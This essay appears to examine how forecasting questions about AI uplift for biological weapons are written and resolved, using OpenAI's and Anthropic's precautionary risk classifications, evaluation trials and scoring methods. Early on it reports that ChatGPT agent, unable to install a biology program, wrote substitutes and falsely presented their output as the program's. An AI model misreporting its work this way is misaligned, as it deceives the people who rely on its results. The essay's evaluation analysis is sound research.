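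The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but not the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them, even GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. SecureBio picked ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent was also nearly perfect at designing DNA fragments for a common assembly method. But when it couldn't install a specialised biology program, it wrote substitutes and falsely presented their output as the program's.

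Seven experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought novices would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work. None of the biology tests that OpenAI listed compared novices who used the model with novices who didn't.

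On this evidence, "Does ChatGPT agent meaningfully help novices?" resolves NO under "NO unless shown", because nobody had shown that it does. It resolves YES under "YES unless excluded", because OpenAI hadn't excluded meaningful help and described its tests as a lower bound on what the model could do. Under three-way resolution it is inconclusive, which is closest to what OpenAI reported. "Does OpenAI treat the model as High in biology?" is a separate question, and the answer is plainly yes.

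### One question, two outcomes

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, had already asked about this risk level in a forecasting survey of 421 people, run between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation" CBRN score (its risk before any safeguards) of High or higher. The median forecast was 30%.

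In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that the question relied on. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, told respondents in May that the CBRN question would resolve AMBIGUOUS because the new framework tracked those risks differently. OpenAI then released ChatGPT agent, and the organisers eventually resolved the question YES. Epoch AI published the results in an analysis written with the organisers, which refers readers to the survey's page for the reasons behind each resolution and doesn't mention the earlier plan to resolve this question as ambiguous. Under the Brier score, a 30% forecast would score 0.49 if the question resolved YES and 0.09 if it resolved NO, while an ambiguous question wouldn't count.

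The old framework's bar for High included helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat. Many respondents had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful uplift. Epoch wrote that this doubt "turned out wrong", because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

That is a stronger claim than OpenAI made when it first used the High classification. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post, quotes the same "definitive evidence" disclaimer from OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and points out that OpenAI didn't claim to be confident that the model *couldn't* help. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent could help people create biological weapons. This is the better reading of those two decisions. Epoch could be right about GPT-5.2, which came later, but its analysis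 gives no evidence from novices who used the model.

The respondents may have been wrong mostly about OpenAI. Epoch thinks a small part of the explanation is that some of them overestimated the company's incentive to underreport risk, and it puts more weight on their doubts about uplift. But in the Active Site trial, which used models from the same summer as ChatGPT agent, the typical forecaster expected too much uplift. A person could have correctly doubted that models would help novices much and still lost points on the survey, because OpenAI classified its models as High without waiting for proof.

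The resolution is defensible, since the question was about what OpenAI reported and OpenAI put the model in the High category. AMBIGUOUS would also have been defensible, because "we are treating this as High" isn't quite a score of High, and the category had changed.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) has the same wording as the survey question. Its nine forecasters put the chance at 40% in July 2025, and *AI and Biological Risk* quoted 65% for a question with this wording after GPT-5 came out. In July 2026, half a year after the question was due to resolve, Metaculus showed 10% and had still not resolved it, though it had resolved the companion question about cybersecurity as Yes. The 10% is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed because so few people took part, but anyone who thought the ChatGPT agent announcement met the criteria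 should have been close to 100%.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) uses a stricter verb, "achieved". The question was still open in November 2025, four months after the release of ChatGPT agent, and its only forecaster expected an AI system to reach High in biological or chemical capability in April 2026.

### Claude Opus 4 and four markets

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before OpenAI, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it, which put the burden of proof on exclusion. Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic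 STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

Anthropic had been able to rule out this risk for every earlier model. But Opus 4's users had scored 2.53 times as high as the control group in the acquisition trial, and Anthropic said that clearly ruling out the risk was "not possible" for this model. It also gave reasons for the protections that had little to do with how dangerous the model was. It wanted them in place before it needed them, and it wanted practice at improving them.

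Four Manifold markets then had to deal with this announcement:

- Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* left the decision to its writer's best judgement and resolved YES on 23 May 2025. One trader objected that the market was about a model's capabilities, not its safeguards. The reply was that if Anthropic has to deploy the precautions, the model is ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works!"
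- Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required an announcement "without hedging". Its writer planned to resolve it YES, then held back when a trader quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold.
- Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* accepted the announcement provisionally. The writer allowed six months in case Anthropic changed its mind or an older model turned out to qualify, and resolved the market in November.
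- A fourth market on Manifold, by the writer of the provisional one, required Anthropic to have trained a model and "found it to qualify". Here the writer's answer was "not yet".

These people had all read the same statement and agreed on the facts, but they disagreed about how to treat a capability that Anthropic had neither confirmed nor excluded. None of the markets had a written rule for that case. The odds on the "without hedging" market stood at 89% at one point after the trader's objection, and *AI and Biological Risk* quoted 37%. Traders were presumably guessing what Anthropic would say next and how the writer would read it.

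The six-month window was a good idea because it gave Anthropic time to correct a precautionary decision. But it also meant that if Anthropic said nothing, the market would settle on the answer that Opus 4 was over the threshold, even if Anthropic had never found that it was.

### When companies stop ruling things in or out

By early 2026 Anthropic was also finding it harder to rule out capabilities in other areas. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version defined capability levels with safeguards for each, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it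 couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's report on the model, describes a shift from binary "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds to overall judgements of risk. Anthropic still had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It thought the model had likely crossed CB-1, which concerns known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. More than a dozen experts tested the model, and their median rating of its uplift was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but didn't consistently produce new insights. It was poor at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to suggest complicated plans over practical ones.

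Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. An outside review of the public evidence agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but found the basis for that judgement thin. The judgement depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model may have had far fewer resources than the people it was compared with. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent check of the evidence it kept private.

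Each of these judgements would resolve a question differently depending on the clause:

| Anthropic's judgement | NO unless Anthropic says the model crossed the threshold | YES unless Anthropic rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and CBRN-3: cannot rule it out | NO | YES |
| Mythos Preview and CB-1: likely crossed | Depends on whether "likely" is enough | YES |
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 and CB-2: not crossed | NO | NO if the company's judgement is enough, YES if the question requires a tested margin |

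Thresholds can also change while a question is open. Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) is about "CBRN risk level 4" and can stay open until 2036, but Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview used CB-1 and CB-2 instead. The simplest protection is to use the definition from a fixed date. The Manifold question about OpenAI's High thresholds uses the definitions from 19 December 2023, even if OpenAI later changes them. The question's writer judges the outcome and has to be at least 90% confident that a model has met one of the thresholds.

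### Why make developers prove it?

The main argument for putting the burden on developers rests on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards would do nine times as much damage as putting strong safeguards on a harmless one. Strong safeguards are then the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%, because at 10% the expected damage from the two mistakes is equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). A company that waited for definitive evidence of danger before adding strong safeguards would add them far too late.

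Developers are also in the best position to produce the evidence. They can test a model without its safeguards before anyone else has it, and they can pay for a trial. A developer that runs no tests gets the answer it wants under "NO unless shown", but has to pay for good tests to get that answer under "YES unless excluded".

The objection is that no finite set of tests can show that a model never helps anyone, so nobody can meet an unlimited burden of proof. A question that resolves YES unless somebody excludes all uplift is certain to resolve YES, even for a model as weak as GPT-2, which makes it as uninformative as a question that resolves NO because nobody is testing.

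If no model can meet the burden of proof, developers also have no reason to try, and the resulting safeguards don't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Such safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic said that its ASL-3 safety classifiers use extra computing power and may occasionally block legitimate requests.

### An exclusion that developers can meet

The best reply is to require a bounded inability argument, a case that a model can't do certain things under stated conditions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could make one for hacking. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model to cause serious harm, then picks test tasks that stand in for each one. It specifies the conditions of each test, such as the tools the model gets, and reports the results. Because the template breaks the overall claim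 into smaller ones with evidence for each, a critic can say exactly where the argument fails. For example, the list may leave out an attack, or a test may be harder than the real attack it stands in for.

OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent contains most of the pieces of such an argument. OpenAI built a simulated network like that of a small online retailer and tested whether the model could steal data from it. The model failed in all 30 attempts without help. It also failed every time when given a rough plan, but usually succeeded when given partial code for the solution. OpenAI concluded that the model was below High for cybersecurity, while treating it as High for biology.

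If the attempts were independent, thirty failures exclude a success rate above 9.5% per attempt for this network and these tools. At a 9.5% rate, an attacker would still have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts (1 − 0.905¹² ≈ 0.70). So the developer has to say how many attempts a real attacker could make before being caught, or run many more tests.

The argument must also state the date up to which it applies. OpenAI's newest models have beaten much harder simulated networks, so a 2025 exclusion can't be used to judge what they can do.

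Inability is harder to show in biology, because models now beat experts on most of the quick tests that developers once used to show it. Developers are left with slow trials with people and judgements like Anthropic's about CB-2. Those judgements are bounded inability arguments of a kind, since they name specific weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement. But they have no numerical margin, and a forecaster can't calculate how large an uplift they would have missed.

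### YES without uplift

Even a bounded burden creates new distortions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives novices an uplift of at least ten points, and otherwise no uplift at all. There is also a 50% chance that somebody completes a trial the size of Active Site's before the deadline. A trial like that has about an 80% chance of excluding a ten-point uplift if the model gives none, and at most about a 5% chance if the uplift is real. The chance of an exclusion is therefore

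0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 21%

and the question has a 79% chance of resolving YES. After a YES, the forecaster's belief in the uplift should rise from 50% to only 62%. Nearly four in ten YES resolutions would be about models that give no uplift, mostly because nobody had run the trial.

A smaller margin makes this worse. With the same number of people, a trial of a useless model would exclude a five-point uplift only about a third of the time. A question writer who chooses a strict margin to be safe may therefore write a question that nearly always resolves YES.

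The timing problem also reverses. Under "NO unless shown", only a YES can come early. Under "YES unless excluded", an exclusion can resolve the question NO at any time, but a default YES has to wait for the deadline. If demonstrations are rare, most early resolutions will be NO, and anyone who checks the record too soon will think the forecasts were too high.

If the question depends on how a company classifies a model, forecasters have to predict how cautious the company will be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model gives real uplift, and that the company would apply strict safeguards 95% of the time if it does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The right forecast of strict safeguards is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 70%. If the company then applies them, forecasters should raise their probability of real uplift from 30% to about 40%. If a company applied strict safeguards to every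 new model, forecasters could easily predict the answer, but it would give them no evidence about whether a model gives real uplift.

Companies can make that decision before a model exists. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had said in an announcement about cybersecurity that it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk.

A forecast on this kind of question can be high for reasons that have little to do with uplift. FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, from November 2026, gives a 78% chance of YES by 21 May 2027. The question resolves YES if Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed one of its next-tier thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch thinks safeguards are the likelier route, and its reasons are mainly about Anthropic's schedule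 for security work and risk reports. It treats new biological or hacking abilities as secondary and says that the latest model, Mythos 5.2, remains below CB-2, so the 78% should not be read as the chance of a dangerous new capability. Its main doubts are about delays and whether Anthropic will call its new measures a policy update instead of an activation.

Putting the burden of proof on developers also rewards weak tests. A company that needs to rule out uplift could give novices too little time, or a task too hard for anyone to finish, and then report that the model made no difference. The clause therefore has to require evidence that the test could have detected uplift.

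### A sample clause

The clause below is for a question about one named model. It uses the core tasks from the Active Site trial.

> The model's developer carries the burden of proof. This question resolves as "Not excluded" unless a published trial excludes an uplift of ten percentage points or more in the share of novices who complete all three core tasks. To count, the trial's researchers must have registered their plan before starting, given participants the model without biological safeguards, and compared them with a group that had only the internet. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the uplift must be below ten points. A third group, taught by an experienced biologist, must have succeeded significantly more often than the internet-only group. Three reviewers, named in the question and not paid by the developer, decide by majority whether a trial counts. The developer's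 risk classification, choice of safeguards and statements about what it can rule out do not count as evidence for either outcome. An exclusion expires twelve months after publication, or as soon as the developer updates the model, and must still be in force on 31 December 2028.

Either the developer or an outside group can run the trial, but if nobody does, the developer gets the unfavourable answer. The taught group serves as a positive control.

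The question would have resolved as "Not excluded" for both ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4 at release, and the companies' precautionary language would have made no difference. The Active Site trial wouldn't have changed either result because, although it excluded a ten-point uplift, its participants could choose among several models and it had no taught group.

The expiry date needs care because trials are slow. If an exclusion lasted six months from the end of the laboratory work, the Active Site result would have expired in February 2026, the month the paper was published. If the six months ran from publication instead, the evidence could be a year and a half old before it expired. Ending the exclusion whenever the developer updates the model would reduce the reliance on outdated evidence, but it wouldn't account for better tools that other people build around an unchanged model.

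The clause also avoids the words YES and NO, since "Not excluded" is an accurate description of a model that nobody has tested.

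## How can forecasters be asked about uplift that no study will settle?

Question writers may want to know whether forecasters think a model helps attackers, regardless of who tests it. Fixed-protocol questions and burden-of-proof clauses don't measure that belief, but question writers can try three other methods: inferring it from the answers to several linked questions, asking how likely harm is under stated conditions, or scoring forecasters against each other when there is no outcome to score them on.

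### Linked questions

A single forecast of YES combines beliefs about the model with beliefs about who will test it. Linked questions let forecasters state them separately. The example below uses the possible results from the sample question about repeating Active Site's trial, with made-up answers for a hypothetical forecaster.

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Will researchers publish a qualifying trial by the end of 2028? | 50% |
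| If they do, what will it find? | Uplift shown 23%, uplift excluded 64%, inconclusive 13% |
| Will a human-caused epidemic kill at least 100,000 people in 2029? | 0.7% if the trial shows uplift, 0.3% if it excludes uplift, 0.4% if it is inconclusive or nobody runs it |

None of these questions asks whether the uplift is real, but an analyst can work that out from the second answer and the trial's error rates. Suppose the forecaster thinks the model adds either nothing or 20 percentage points to novices' success rate. With 76 people per group, the trial would show uplift about 96% of the time if the gain is 20 points, and 5% of the time if there is no gain. If u is the forecaster's probability that the uplift is real, then

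0.96u + 0.05(1 − u) = 0.23

which gives u = 0.18/0.91, or about 20%.

The belief implied by a forecast depends on the size of uplift the forecaster has in mind. A trial would detect a ten-point gain only 62% of the time, so the same 23% forecast would then imply a belief of 32%. Forecasts for the other results help to tell these cases apart, because a forecaster thinking of a ten-point gain should give an exclusion a probability of 56% instead of 64%.

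The harm forecasts show how much the forecaster thinks novices' uplift matters outside the laboratory. They can also be checked for consistency. The forecasts for each trial result, weighted by the chance of that result, average about 0.4%, the same as the forecast if nobody runs the trial. If the forecaster had given 0.2% for a world without a trial, the answers would conflict unless the forecaster saw the decision to run a trial as a sign of danger.

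Parry and colleagues used a linked set of questions like this in their survey about the Active Site trial, and added a middle question about whether novices could complete a full virus protocol. After learning the trial's result, forecasters lowered their estimate on the middle question much more than their estimate of outbreak risk. Without the middle question, the small change in the outbreak estimate might have looked as if forecasters hadn't taken the trial seriously.

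### When the choice of tests gives away the answer

The analyst's 20% is right only if the decision to run the trial is unrelated to whether the model helps. Suppose instead that funders mostly pay for trials after alarming early signs, so that a trial happens 60% of the time if the uplift is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. For a forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that the uplift is real, the chance of a trial is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%. If a trial happens, the probability that the uplift is real is then 0.12 / 0.28, or 43%.

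This forecaster should give about 44% to "uplift shown" if the trial runs. An analyst who put 44% into the formula would get 43%, more than twice the forecaster's actual belief. If developers mainly test models they expect to pass, the analyst's estimate would be too low instead. With the two rates swapped, it would be 8%.

An analyst could correct for this if they knew how likely a trial is when the model gives uplift and how likely it is when the model doesn't. Forecasters can estimate both probabilities, but nobody can score those estimates without knowing whether the uplift is real.

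A lottery would solve the problem more cleanly. A funder could publish designs for ten trials, collect forecasts on all of them, then draw one at random to run. Forecasters could infer nothing about uplift from which trial was chosen, and they would have a reason to answer all ten honestly because they wouldn't know which one would be run. The funder would have to run the chosen trial even if it looked dull, which may be hard to promise when trials are so expensive.

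### The 2025 survey of biological risk

Conditional forecasts can also link AI directly to harm without a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute asked them for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked again under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

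| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test. Reflection describes it as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of whether a model can help someone carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

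Most respondents didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The condition in the respondents' forecast was therefore met years earlier than most of them expected.

The forecasters expected AI to match the virologists late, which helps to explain the low baseline. Suppose one person gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. That person must have put the chance of a match by then at 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Group medians don't have to fit this limit exactly, but the example shows how an unexpected capability can make a baseline out of date.

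If the respondents meant what they said, they should have raised their forecasts to about 1.5% after o3's result. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey them again to find out whether they had. Parry and colleagues' panel answered a slightly broader question after o3 had passed the threshold, and its median was still 0.3%. The two groups were mostly or entirely different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, but it is a reason not to treat 1.5% as experts' current estimate of the risk.

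### Why 1.5% is not the effect of the model

The survey's answers don't support a causal estimate, so subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% doesn't show that a model with this skill adds 1.2 percentage points of risk. A forecaster who hears that AI matched top virologists by early 2026 also learns that AI progress was faster than expected, and fast progress might raise the risk in other ways.

In a made-up example, AI progress has a 10% chance of being fast and a 90% chance of being slow. The risk of an epidemic is 1.8% if progress is fast and 0.2% if it is slow. The chance that a model passes the virology test is 80% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Virology skill adds no risk of its own, but the forecast risk still more than triples, from 0.36% overall to 1.2% given a pass, because a pass raises the probability of fast progress from 10% to 64%.

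One pair of answers in the 2025 survey fits this explanation. Experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on a test, and at 1.25% if AI actually enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If the test mattered only because of what it implied about novices, the second estimate should have been much higher than the first. The gap is small enough to be noise, though, and people may find it hard to give consistent answers across so many scenarios.

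Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use mask mandates to illustrate the same problem. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates them, because governments are more likely to act when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues address this by having forecasters assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same in the short run.

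The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute says only that such comparisons let it "partially identify" the added risk. A world with rapid AI progress would probably also differ in its investment, politics and regulation.

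A question writer could ask about uplift through an imaginary experiment: "If 10,000 novices each spent a year trying to make this virus, how many would succeed with the internet alone, and how many if they also had this model?" The difference between the two answers, divided by 10,000, is the forecaster's estimate of uplift. Unlike a forecast of epidemics, this question separates uplift from the number of people who would attempt an attack. But nobody will run the experiment, so there will be no result for an ordinary scoring rule to compare with the forecast.

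### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with other people's forecasts. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Team members share research and arguments, then each submits a forecast.
3. The organisers find each team's median forecast.
4. Each person wins more money the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

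If the other team is careful and has the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess about the team's median is usually the same as their best guess about the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Prizes went to the most accurate forecasters in one group, to those closest to a panel of superforecasters in a second, and to random winners in a third. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The second group did significantly better than the third and about as well as the first.

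That is encouraging, but people competing on accuracy did significantly better on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values people thought possible. The superforecasters were themselves competing on accuracy. So the experiment shows that people can do well by predicting a panel that is trying to be right, but it doesn't test two panels rewarded only for matching each other.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters had only each other's forecasts to match. In summer 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But two teams can reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and both be wrong. These teams' combined median for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, while the reported total was nearly 379,000.

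Agreement can also come from laziness. Suppose three people get a prize only if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. If all three write zero, none of them can gain by being the only one to change their answer, and zero takes no work. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for uplift, since experts who have read the same studies still disagree.

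Secret evidence is a bigger problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so a forecaster who knows the fact does better by using it. But if the fact is an unpublished trial at an AI company, each person's chance of finding it might be 0.1%. The other team would then miss it 95% of the time, and the person who knows most about uplift would do best to ignore the trial.

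Forecasters who expect others to be wrong have the same incentive. Most forecasters greatly overestimated how many people in the Active Site trial's model group would succeed. Under reciprocal scoring against a similar panel, a forecast of 25% would have beaten a forecast of 5%, even though 5% was almost exactly right. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 people who answered a follow-up survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, but the difference averaged only 15%.

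In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose scoring people on how well they predict others' judgements of which questions are informative. This could help with linked sets, where someone has to decide which trial is worth running.

### A market that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster as the stand-in for the truth. The procedure is:

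1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small, fixed probability.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference for scoring.
4. Most people earn a score for how far they moved the market towards the reference. The last few, including the person who set it, get a flat fee instead.

If the previous forecast was a, yours is b and the last one is r, your score is

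r × ln(b/a) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Suppose you raise the probability of uplift from 20% to 30%. You score about +0.08 if the market ends at 40% and about −0.03 if it ends at 20%.

The last person can learn from everyone's forecasts and has some information of their own, so their forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. But an earlier forecaster might try to mislead them instead of reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough people with new information come afterward to dilute that forecaster's influence. Those too close to the end to have enough people after them get the flat fee. With a 1% chance of ending after each forecast, the market lasts 100 forecasts on average. If the last 20 people get the flat fee, each forecaster has about an 18% chance of being one of them.

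Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start with the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. These assumptions are hard to meet for uplift. Many forecasters will have read the same laboratory trial, and if it misled them, the last forecast will contain the same mistake. The market will then pay people for agreeing with that forecast, even if everyone is honest.

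The design also has dishonest equilibria. Everyone could repeat the first forecast, but then nobody would move the market and all the scores would be zero, which is less than honest forecasters can expect. That makes copying unattractive if research takes no effort. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the case where it does take effort for later work, and they call experiments on their design the most important next step.

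There is little evidence from simpler designs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns that a standard market that pays out at its own final price is a bubble, because no underlying value anchors the price. It describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, in which researchers paid traders at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market got 75% of the outcomes right, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory experiment in which people traded in a self-resolving market much as they would in an ordinary one. The experiment shows that traders may treat such a market as normal, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that prices would stay accurate once traders learned to exploit it.

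Organisers can at least check whether a panel deserves trust by including questions that will get answers. Alongside the question about 10,000 novices, they could ask the same people to forecast the result of a trial already under way, then publish the panel's error next to its estimate of uplift.
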